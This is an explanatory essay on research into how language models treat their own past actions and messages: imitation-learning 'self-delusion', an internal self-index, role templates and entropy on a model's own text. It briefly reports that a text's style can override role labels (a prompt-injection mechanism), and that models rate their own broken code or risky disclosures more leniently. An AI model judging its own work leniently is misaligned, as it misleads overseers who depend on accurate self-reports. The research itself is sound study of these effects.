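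In the box game, the model chooses without knowing θ, so when it opens box 1 during training, the prize is there only half the time. If it predicted a prize with certainty, it would receive an enormous penalty in the other half, so training pushes its prediction to 1/2. If the game has a second round with the same boxes, an expert watching a model that has just found a frog will always name the other box, so the model learns to switch. The paper proves that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way converges on the predictions that treat all its past actions as interventions. The model doesn't have to represent θ explicitly or apply the rule for do(*a*), because its training histories already have the right statistics.

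### Why recordings are not enough

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, which a recording can't do. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what was in box 1. The trainers could switch to a recording that starts with box 1, but the prize may have been in a different box in that one. No recording of this expert ever shows a frog, so a model could train on any number of them and learn only that opening a box reveals a prize.

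Ortega and colleagues concluded in 2021 that learning to act from demonstrations alone was an open problem and would require assumptions about the hidden causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) addresses this problem with algorithms for imitating experts from recordings with hidden causes. One idea is to use the history of an episode to infer what the expert could see.

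Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model can learn more from recordings than this argument might suggest. They trained a transformer-based agent to imitate an expert in small systems of five linked variables. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximise a target variable. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E. In the test, D was the most important variable for raising E, and the agent could run its own experiments. It discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward.

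They present this as a complement to the 2021 paper, and the two results are compatible. Lampinen's expert first followed a fixed routine, then chose actions based on results that the agent could also see, so it had no hidden knowledge of the system that would lead the agent to infer wrongly. The important difference between recordings is therefore whether the person in them is finding something out or already knows it. The web has both kinds, such as debugging logs, in which people test guesses, and encyclopedia articles, which state facts that the writers looked up elsewhere.

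### When the error disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, a variable θ that affects both the expert's action and what happens next but that the model cannot observe. If the model can observe θ, or if θ doesn't exist, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same answer. For example, each move in Othello-GPT's random training games depended only on chance and the visible moves before it. That network has no way to mark its own moves, but it doesn't need one to predict such games.

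Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible in many practical cases, because the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. This is right on average, but better information makes large errors rarer without making them smaller. Suppose the boxes have labels that are correct 95% of the time, and box 1 is labelled as containing the prize. The model will open box 1 with probability 0.95, and conditioning on that action then makes it certain of a prize when it should be 95% sure. One time in twenty, it will open box 2 and be just as certain of a prize, when the correct probability is 5%.

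For a chatbot, this suggests that the danger is greatest for facts that writers normally know but the prompt doesn't contain, such as names, dates and citations.

### Do role markers and further training supply what was missing?

A chat template marks which text belongs to the assistant, so it could provide the separate symbol for do(*x*). But the model has to learn in training what the marker means. Supervised fine-tuning often puts answers by knowledgeable people under the assistant header. In those examples, assistant text is evidence of what its writer knew, and a model that learns this will trust its own guesses because they appear under the header. The marker helps only if the model also trains on text it wrote itself, with some signal about how that text turned out. In a parallel case, *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that one model family's recognition of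 its own text depended on the assistant header after supervised fine-tuning but no longer did after preference training.

Douglas and colleagues used a padlock game to test what happens when a model is trained on its own actions. The lock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until the switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. It could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the rest, and it wrongly predicted that its guesses would open the lock.

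The researchers measured this delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. The divergence was 1.39 after training on the experts and fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, with the failures labelled as failures. This further training corrected the model's expectations about its own guesses but hardly improved its play, as its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The training needed no expert, only a record of whether the lock opened.

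Douglas and colleagues also identified a related error about the model's *future* actions. In a three-round card game, a player who plays three diamonds always wins, while a player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever happens next. They train a model on games by random players, then ask it to play like a winner. Most random players who start with a diamond fail to play two more, so two-thirds of the winners in the data started with a heart, and the model usually does too. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play the rest correctly. The model treats its first card as evidence that a random player is choosing the cards. They prove that repeatedly training the model on its own winning games removes this error in the limit. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of this training raised the model's average score when playing first from 0.71 to 0.83.

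Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of post-training, also trains models on their own outputs and scores the results, so it should reduce both errors. Some recent methods are even closer to counterfactual teaching. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), an expert model critiques an agent's attempts at a task using the reference solution and the user's full scenario, which the agent doesn't see. Withholding this information from the expert reduced the agent's success by 7.5% on average, whereas simplifying the expert's instructions had a much smaller effect. *PR-OPD* (2026) uses an agent as its own teacher by giving one copy a lesson drawn from the finished attempt. The lesson improved the teacher's actions but barely changed its token probabilities, which counterfactual teaching relies on, so the method trains the agent to match the teacher's internal states instead. Both papers measure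 only task success, so we don't know how much self-delusion remained.

### Tests on language-model agents

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a text version of a ten-armed bandit problem, with a made-up history in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. The researchers attribute this habit to supervised pretraining and note that it resembles the copying seen in imitation learning.

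This looks like latching, but the test doesn't isolate self-delusion, because the prompt listed the past actions as things the model had "tried/seen", which doesn't specify who chose them. The larger model also had a different problem, poor exploration. Its choices responded to rewards, but it settled too early on the best arm it had found so far and tried only about 65% of the arms in 50 rounds.

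Training on bandits increased exploration in Schmied's experiments, but it does not reliably fix the problem. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models tended to pick the best arm either almost always or very rarely within an episode, because they committed to an arm sooner than the untrained model. Larger commercial models show a milder form of this behavior. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek almost always started with the first of two equally good arms and tended to stay with it after an early win.

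*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's past mistakes cause new ones. The model kept a running total, looking up a number and adding it at each turn. The researchers rewrote its earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100, counting only whether it updated the total correctly. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. This held even for models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct.

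Self-delusion is one explanation, with the writer's reliability as the hidden cause. A transcript full of mistakes suggests a careless writer, so a good predictor will predict more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models are producing the most likely continuation. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to give correct answers, or because they worked out each answer from scratch. The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which favours the second explanation. If so, these models avoid the error by ignoring their past actions rather than by interpreting them correctly.

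Deleting the model's past messages has a similar effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method, UMAP, and later another, t-SNE. When the model could see its earlier reply, it reused a setting that only UMAP has, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. Across real conversations with four models, replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as or better than keeping them in full, while removing them entirely reduced quality slightly. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a system that deletes replies only after detecting that they have misled the model, then rebuilds the task from the user's messages. An AI judge preferred its results to those from keeping the full history or routinely deleting replies.

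The bandit calculation shows why deletion is only a rough substitute for intervening. Intervening drops the evidence in the *choice* of arm 3 but keeps the evidence in its outcome. Deleting the choice loses both, because "no reward" is useless to a player who doesn't know which arm they pulled. Similarly, "the second one is not working" makes no sense without the list it refers to.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice from a fictitious second model, and asked for a final answer. They left the first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others. Seeing the first answer should make no difference, because it adds no evidence about the city.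 But the model changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Some of the changes in the hidden trials were random variation between samples. Seeing the first answer also made the model more confident in it, which is better evidence of an error.

The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. This doesn't fit the simplest version of self-delusion, in which a model cannot tell its own actions from an expert's, so both sway it equally. The model gave its own answer *more* weight as evidence, although under do(*x*) it should give that answer none. It may have learned from its training data that assistants stand by what they have said.

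None of these experiments tracks a model's belief about a hidden cause while the model acts, though the tools for this now exist. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to estimate what an agent in a small grid world represents about its position, a key and a locked door. The agent sees the whole grid at every step and none of its past actions, so self-delusion cannot arise. A direct test would hide part of the grid, fine-tune the agent on experts who could see all of it, and read the probes after the agent moves but before it sees the result. If the agent treats its move as an intervention, its estimate of the hidden part should stay the same.

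## Whether 25 chat models mark their own messages internally

A chat model can treat its earlier messages as its own actions only if something inside it distinguishes them from everyone else's. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers for such a mark, called the self-index. Thirteen models had it, and seven of those could also identify their own messages when asked. No model without the mark could. This is good evidence that some current models have learned a self/world distinction, although in the clearest case it depends heavily on a small piece of formatting.

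### The same text under three headers

The researchers wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I", "you", role names or instructions. One begins "Ledger page Qingwu 1 lists three entries". They put each text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's own chat template. This message opened the conversation, and a user message followed. Because the words were the same in all three, any difference in the model's internal vectors had to come from the header or other formatting the template added.

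At each layer, they computed the distance ratio described earlier. With *D* for the distance between two of the assistant (A), user (U) and system (S) versions of a text, it is

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and each is 8 units from the assistant version. Then $R_A$ is 2/8 = 0.25, while the ratios for the user and system roles are both 8/5 = 1.6. The researchers counted a layer as carrying the self-index if the assistant's ratio was the lowest for at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. They measured this both on the message and at the point where the model begins its answer. A model has a self-index if any layer beyond the first third of the network carries it.

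This rule tests how consistently the assistant version stands apart, but not by how much. $R_A$ is the smallest ratio whenever the user and system versions are the closest pair, and some pair among three points is always closest, so a model that barely distinguished the roles could still pass. This is not a concern for Qwen3.8-27B, because its assistant version stood apart at all 64 layers in all 75 texts, and the shift pointed in much the same direction regardless of topic.

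### How large the mark is

Two other measures give a better idea of size. For the first, the researchers compared the model's next-token predictions along the message under the three headers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They divided the assistant version's divergence from the other two versions by the divergence between those two. The median ratio was 5.1 in models that recognise their own messages, 1.3 in those that only carry the index, and 0.46 in those that do neither.

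The mathematics predicts roughly this relationship. If the final internal state shifts by a small amount δ, the divergence between the two predictions is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

where *F* (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of change. There is no term in δ alone because the divergence is zero at δ = 0 and can never be negative. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the divergence, and the ratio of divergences should be about $1/R_A^2$ at the last layer. Across the 25 models, the two quantities ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.94), though the ratio grew somewhat more slowly than the square. The predictions are therefore not independent evidence of a mark. They do show that the mark affects what the model does even when nobody asks about authorship.

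The second measure compares the size of the difference in the last third of a message with its size in the first third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and other text kept 99% of its size, while the difference between user and system text kept 50%.

For comparison, the researchers also changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". In models that recognise their own messages, this changed the predictions by a median of 8% of the change caused by moving the text from the assistant's turn to the user's. In models with neither capacity, the figure was 81%, so moving the text affected their predictions little more than changing an ordinary word did.

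### Asking who wrote the message

The researchers then asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?", and offered the answers "you", "the user" and "the system". They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other message types. The table shows all seven models that passed and four that did not, each in the mode where it did best.

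| Model | Layers with the index on the message | "You" for assistant messages | "You" for other messages, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 25 of 36 | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64 of 64 | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 of 24 | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 38 of 48 | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 of 45 | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 32 of 32 | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 64 of 64 | 17% | 5% |
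| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 40 of 40 | 9% | 0% |
| phi-4 | 35 of 40 | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 of 64 | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 64 | 0% | 0% |

The label "recognises" covers a wide range of results. EXAONE passed even though it classified most of its own messages as not its own, and GLM-4.6V-Flash narrowly failed. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have no self-index because the layers that distinguish assistant text from other text are all in the first third of the network.

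All seven recognisers were among the 13 models with the index. To find out how likely this was by chance, the researchers assumed that recognition has nothing to do with the index, so that any seven of the 25 models were equally likely to be the recognisers. There are 480,700 ways to choose seven models from 25, and 1,716 ways to choose them from the 13 with the index:

$$P = \binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7} = \frac{1{,}716}{480{,}700} \approx 0.004$$

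The calculation assumes the models are independent, which is generous, because two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two belong to the Qwen3.8 family. The probability also depends on how often a layer must single out the assistant version. If 70% of texts is enough, 16 models have the index and the probability rises to 0.024.

The two capacities are almost inevitably linked, because a model computes its answer from its internal state. A model that says "you" only about assistant messages must therefore represent those messages differently somewhere. It is less obvious that this difference should appear when the next message only asks the model to respond, as it did in the runs that measured the index. The six models that carry the index but fail the question are perhaps more informative, because they show that a model can mark its own messages without being able to report on them.

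Conversations rarely start with an assistant message, so the researchers also tested 17 models with the message placed after a user's request. Five recognised their own messages, and again none did so without the index. Gemma-4-31B showed both capacities in this test but neither in the first, so a negative result can depend on where the message appears.

### Swapping eight coordinates per layer

To test whether the models use the mark, the researchers applied the coordinate swap described earlier. At each layer, they swapped the values along the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most. They had found these directions using texts that they kept out of the later tests. Eight directions are a tiny part of the residual stream, which has 5,120 dimensions in Qwen3.8-27B, according to Qwen's model card.

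*Removal* replaces an assistant message's values with those from the user version. The researchers tried it on six of the seven recognisers, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning, and the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every case. They left the role header unedited, and the model could still read it when it answered, which suggests that the model doesn't simply look the author up in the header. Further edits showed that the Qwen and gpt-oss models read the mark mainly at the tokens that close the message.

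*Installation* does the reverse, giving a user message the assistant version's values. This made every model label more user messages as its own, but it closed 65% of the gap between the two kinds of message in Qwen3.8-27B (without reasoning) and only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. The eight directions seem necessary for recognition in all these models but sufficient in only some.

In the control tests, the models still answered at least 93% of questions correctly after either edit when asked for the last number in the message or for an unrelated multiplication. A second control, swapping values along eight random directions, had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B and the gpt-oss models. But it closed 36% of the gap in MiMo and 21% in EXAONE, so the results for these two weak recognisers deserve less confidence.

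### A number game that never asks about authorship

The edits might affect only the answer to one unusual question, so Li and colleagues designed a guessing game in which the model has to act on who wrote a message without being asked who wrote it. The system message explains that a "setter" thinks of a secret number and a "guesser" tries to find it. A setter whose opponent has not yet guessed should reply only "Go ahead". A message such as "I'm the setter for this game" then appears in either the assistant's or the user's turn, and the user tells the model that it is the model's turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the announcement was its own and guess a number if it was the user's.

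Before any edits, MiMo and EXAONE failed by nearly always acting as the setter, no matter who had made the announcement. The other models chose the right role, and the researchers measured how much each edit changed the share of games in which these models acted as the setter. The researchers ran the game under two slightly different system prompts.

| Model | Change after removal, in points (first / second prompt) | Change after installation, in points (first / second prompt) |
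|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not run / −100 | not run / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

The comparison with random directions is more convincing than the result Li and colleagues emphasise, that no edit moved the role in the wrong direction. Edits along random directions changed the share of games in which the models acted as the setter by at most 2 points. The main edits could hardly have moved the role in the wrong direction, because in the checks before editing, the models already acted as the setter in every game with their own announcement, where removal was meant to lower the share, and in none with the user's, where installation was meant to raise it.

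So in the gpt-oss models, the same few coordinates affect both the model's answers about authorship and its behavior. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen3.8-27B. When run without reasoning, it kept playing the setter in every game after an edit that had removed its ability to identify who wrote a message, so it must have had some other way to determine its role.

### Formatting as a rival explanation

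Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block (a pair of markers with nothing between them) before the text of each earlier assistant message, but not before user or system messages. When the researchers used the template's option to omit this block, with reasoning turned off, the model's probability of answering "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The assistant version was now distinct at only 9 of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network. By the study's rule, the model no longer had a self-index.

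The problem extends to all seven recognisers, whose templates all add either an empty reasoning block or a tag before assistant text. At most 13 of the 25 templates do this, so the same exact test gives this pattern a probability of 0.004 or less. Formatting is therefore at least as good as the self-index at predicting which models recognise their own messages.

Li and colleagues found that Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B carry the index although their templates add no such formatting, so the index can form without it. But neither model recognises its own messages. Installation makes models claim user messages that have no extra formatting, so a claim doesn't require the formatting to be present. However, the installed values came from assistant messages that did have it, and the formatting may normally produce those values. The extra tokens also push the text to a later position, but correcting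 the positions left the probability at 0.79, so this shift isn't the only reason the tokens matter.

The best control stopped all later positions in the gpt-oss models from attending to the two tokens their template adds to assistant messages. Gpt-oss-120b still claimed 94% of its own messages, down from 97%, and gpt-oss-20b claimed 61%, down from 77%. Also removing the index coordinates eliminated the remaining claims. Qwen3.8-27B also did better with reasoning turned on, claiming 63% of its messages without the empty block.

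Formatting therefore explains a small part of the mark in gpt-oss-120b and most of it in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning. Qwen's mark is still real, because a block that appears only in assistant messages is a good clue to where a message came from, and a model that uses it treats the two sources differently. But software outside the model adds the block, just as it adds the header, so the block is not an efference copy.

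### Texts that the models did not write

None of the 25 models had written any of the 150 texts, so the study measures how a model treats messages assigned to it as its own. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a deployed model has no record of what it wrote beyond that assignment. This is mostly right, because a transformer receives identical input whether it sampled a text or somebody typed it under the same header. But a model can also recognize its writing by content. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B classified summaries it had written as its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 without a header to identify them, and human-written text with a probability near zero.

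The neutral wording also removes a possible conflict between content and header. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a text's style can outweigh its role label in a model's internal representation of who wrote it. A self-index measured on ledger pages may therefore be less reliable on ordinary conversation.

A test using words that models actually produced suggests that keeping track of them is harder than the header test implies. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a memory test from human psychology for six Gemma and Llama models. In some trials the user supplied a pair of words and the model repeated the second, while in others the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to say where the second word came from.

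When the question came immediately, every model identified its own words 100% of the time. When it came after a whole block of pairs, average accuracy fell to 38% for the models' own words, compared with 76% for the user's. Guessing would give 50%, so the models tended to attribute words to the user. Telling them after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%, which raised accuracy on their own words but lowered it on the user's.

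The role header alone can't distinguish the two kinds of word, because both appear in the model's turn. The model has to check whether the word had already appeared in the user's turn. That information is still in the context after the delay, so the models failed to use it rather than lost it.

### Same architecture, different result

Because Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the self-index, Li and colleagues conclude that architecture alone does not produce the mark.

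The older models' templates don't add the empty reasoning block, which confounds the comparison. Without the block and with reasoning off, Qwen3.8-27B behaves much like its predecessors. It singles out assistant text at 9 layers, against 13 for Qwen3.5-27B and 6 for Qwen3.6-27B, and its probability of claiming its own messages is 0.10, against 0.04 and 0.06. A clear difference remains only with reasoning on, when Qwen3.8-27B claims 63% of its messages without the block and the other two claim 2% or less. With reasoning on, however, Qwen3.8-27B's template also adds an instruction to think carefully, which the older templates lack. The conclusion about architecture is probably right, but inserting the same block and instruction into the older models' prompts would test it properly.

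The rest of the sample supports the conclusion more loosely. The index occurs in dense models, mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their network for each token) and models with four parallel residual streams. None of these designs encodes a token's source in its embedding, although some proposed architectures do. Larger models were somewhat more likely to have the index and to recognise their own messages, but scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions were almost unrelated to either.

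If training makes the difference, it is not clear what kind. Li and colleagues conjecture that the index forms when training rewards a model for telling inside from outside, as in reinforcement learning in agent settings, where a model has to keep its own records apart from tool results and user input. They have not tested this. Qwen reports that Qwen3.5 already had reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments", yet Qwen3.5-27B lacks the index, so agent training in general can't be sufficient, though a particular kind or amount of it might be. Another possible explanation is Qwen3.8's template, which by default keeps the reasoning block in every past assistant message. If training used the same format, the model had an easy cue to learn from. Measuring the index in checkpoints from before and after each stage of training would help distinguish these explanations.

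A model without the self-index may still represent roles in other ways. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller relative of one of the models that lack it. They had the model reflect on 720 conversations, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's, and took the difference between the average internal states in the two cases. Adding the resulting vector at one layer while the model wrote requests raised its score for sounding like a real user from 1.5 to 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.05. So the model has a direction for speaking as a user or as an assistant, but this result doesn't show whether it uses that direction to keep track of who wrote an earlier message.

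### Moving a mistake out of the model's own turn

If models treat their own text differently from other text, they should also judge it differently. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models had a "blind spot", meaning they corrected an error when it came from someone else but missed the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind-spot rate averages 64.5% across 14 open models and that adding the single word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%, so the models can evidently find the errors but don't usually check for them.

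Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the role label is responsible. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and kept the tasks where the model did not object. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, in some runs after repeating the claim word for word in a user message, a tool result or a block of stored memory in the system message. A separate model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. Each combination of model and subject had 30 tasks.

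| Model (arithmetic tasks) | Claim only in the model's own reasoning | Repeated in a user message | Repeated in system memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Phi-4-14B | 20% | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 93% | 93% |

At least one new label raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations tested. The increase for gpt-oss-20b was not significant, since it already caught most of the errors.

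Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so the researchers repeated it inside the model's own reasoning as a control. This raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate by only 7 points. Enclosing the claim in brackets or other markers with no role label raised it by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 for the memory block. So the label matters, but nearly half of the effect could come from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text.

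The models often reached the correct final answer without mentioning the error, and relabelling did not significantly improve those answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to treat it as something separate that they can name and reject. On this view, instruction tuning trains models to respond to other people's messages and gives them little practice in responding to their own.

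Phi-4 appears in both this study and Li and colleagues'. It carries the self-index, but when asked who wrote a message, it rarely answers "you", and does so about as often for others' messages as for its own. Yet it objected to a planted error five times as often when the error also appeared in system memory. It apparently treats the two sources differently without being able to identify them. However, the two experiments used different kinds of text, and nobody has tested whether the self-index causes the difference in error flagging.

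*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect when ten models rated the quality or risk of an action. The models judged the same action more favourably when it appeared in an assistant turn than when a user presented it. Telling a model that it had written something had very little effect. In one test, models rated code patches that they had written. Their ratings separated working code from broken code with a score of 0.99 when a user presented the patches, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.92 when the patches appeared in the model's previous turn, because the model became more lenient towards the broken ones. In a test with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a user's message and 0 in its own turn.

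The bias was strongest when the model had written the text itself, and much weaker or absent when the experimenters had put another author's text in the model's turn. The header alone can't explain this difference. The difference suggests that tests using other authors' texts, including the self-index study, may underestimate how differently models treat their own.

### How the template changes what models say about themselves

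The template also affects how a model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small chat models questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?", with and without the chat template. Removing the template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 53% to 36%, and raised the share describing feelings or experiences from 1% to 15%. Gemma 2 9B went from denying that it had feelings to calling itself "a ceaseless river of data". The weights were the same in both conditions, so such a description can't be a simple readout of a fixed self-model.

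Post-training also matters, since the corresponding base models produced disclaimers in only 12% of answers. The template seems to bring out a way of speaking that the models learned in post-training.

Maczan then looked for an internal direction behind the disclaimers in three of the models. Adding it raised the disclaimer rate by 21 points on average, and subtracting it lowered the rate by 16. When he added it without the template, the models disclaimed at least as often as they normally did with the template. The control failed in Qwen 2.5 7B, where subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered the rate by 10 points but a random direction of the same size lowered it by 25, so the evidence for a specific direction is better for Llama and Gemma. The direction for describing experiences was largely separate. Suppressing disclaimers mostly did not bring such descriptions out, and a drop in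 disclaimers doesn't by itself show that a model has some other view of itself.

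## How chat models react when they read their own text

Li and colleagues used texts that none of their models had written, so their results show the effect of a role label but not whether models react to their own writing. G. and Lindsey tested this in May 2026 and found that a large chat model predicts what comes next with more certainty when the text so far is its own. This is a self/world distinction in the functional sense. But the distinction seems to depend on how predictable the text is, and a model's own text is usually the most predictable text it reads.

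They measured certainty by entropy. At each position, a language model gives every token *v* in its vocabulary a probability $p_v$, and the entropy of that prediction, in units called nats, is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

If the model gives one next token a probability of 100%, the entropy is 0. If it gives two tokens 50% each, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats.

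G. and Lindsey report that next-token entropy is, overall, three to four times lower on on-policy text (text the model itself generated) than on other text. For the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 nats on web text. An entropy of 0.02 nats corresponds to giving one token a probability of 99.7% and a second token the rest, and 1.74 nats to an even choice among nearly six tokens. But web pages also differ from chat replies in subject, style and formatting, so authorship may explain only part of the difference.

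### Five models read one another's answers

Five chat models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" Each model then read all five sets of answers, placed in the assistant's turn. This design separates the effect of authorship from any differences in how predictable each model's answers are to all readers and how confident each reader is about all answers.

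All five readers had their lowest entropy on their own answers. If each reader's lowest entropy fell on one of the five writers at random, this would happen about once in 3,000 trials.

The researchers also gave Llama the answers in a user turn and with no chat template. Its own answers gave the lowest entropy in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn, so authorship and the assistant header both contribute. The base version of Llama did not show this entropy gap on the same answers. However, the chat version had written them, so the base model was not reading its own text, which weakens the comparison as a control.

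The effect grew with model size, from essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Since G. and Lindsey report the three- to fourfold difference across size classes, much of that difference must come from formatting and the type of text. The smaller models also read answers by the same five large models, so the contrast in writing quality changed with the reader's size.

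### When the effect appears in training

OLMo-3 is an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey compared the entropy of each 32-billion-parameter checkpoint on its own text with its entropy on the five large models' answers.

| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in a user turn or with no template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
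| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy | Higher entropy |
| After preference training | Lower entropy | Lower entropy |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower entropy, slightly wider gap | Lower entropy, wider gap |

The base checkpoint did read its own text here, which makes this better evidence that pretraining alone does not produce the effect.

The researchers were surprised that the first two stages of post-training were enough, because neither stage trains a model on text it generates during that training. Lower entropy on a model's own text evidently doesn't require reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues suspect causes the self-index. However, entropy and the self-index are different measures, and the two studies used different models.

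G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop instead. Post-training usually trains the model only on the assistant's messages, which makes it more confident in those messages. Its replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, and because low surprise itself reduces entropy, the model becomes even more confident.

### A signal of how surprising the last token was

The surprise of a token is $-\ln p$, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. In the tea and coffee example, "tea" has a surprise of 0.11 nats and "coffee" 2.30. If the model samples the word itself, its average surprise is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33 nats, which equals the entropy. If another writer chooses "coffee" half the time, the average rises to 1.20 nats. Over many tokens, a model could detect foreign text by checking whether its surprise exceeds its entropy on average.

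To measure how models react to surprise, the researchers took a fixed text, appended one token from each of 20 ranks in the model's prediction, and recorded the entropy *H′* of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope *a* was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the chat model reading web text and the base model reading web text, so in all three cases the model becomes less certain after a token that is more surprising than expected. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in conversation, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. This extra fall may have little to do with authorship, because all the conversation measurements came from the first token of a reply, which often determines much of what follows.

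G. and Lindsey then looked for a signal of surprise inside Llama. They averaged the internal vectors of tokens with similar surprise and found that the averages formed an ordered curve, visible by layer 21 of 80. Moving the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the output's entropy, and moving them towards the low-surprise end lowered it. The same method found a curve for entropy itself, and a probe could read both quantities, but moving the activations along the entropy curve's full range, from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the output's entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats.

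The surprise signal resembles a comparator because it checks an input against a prediction. That prediction must be preliminary, since attention at layer 21 has access only to what the first quarter of the network computed at earlier positions.

But unlike an efference copy, the signal doesn't record what the model chose. If the model samples "coffee", the surprise is 2.30 nats, the same as if someone else had typed the word. A writer who always chose "tea" would cause an average surprise of only 0.11 nats, less than the model's own samples cause, so by this measure the writer's text would look more like the model's than the model's own text does. The base model also reacts to surprise, whoever wrote the text. The signal therefore detects unexpected text in general, and helps identify a model's own text only because that text tends to be less surprising.

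### Topics settled before the first word

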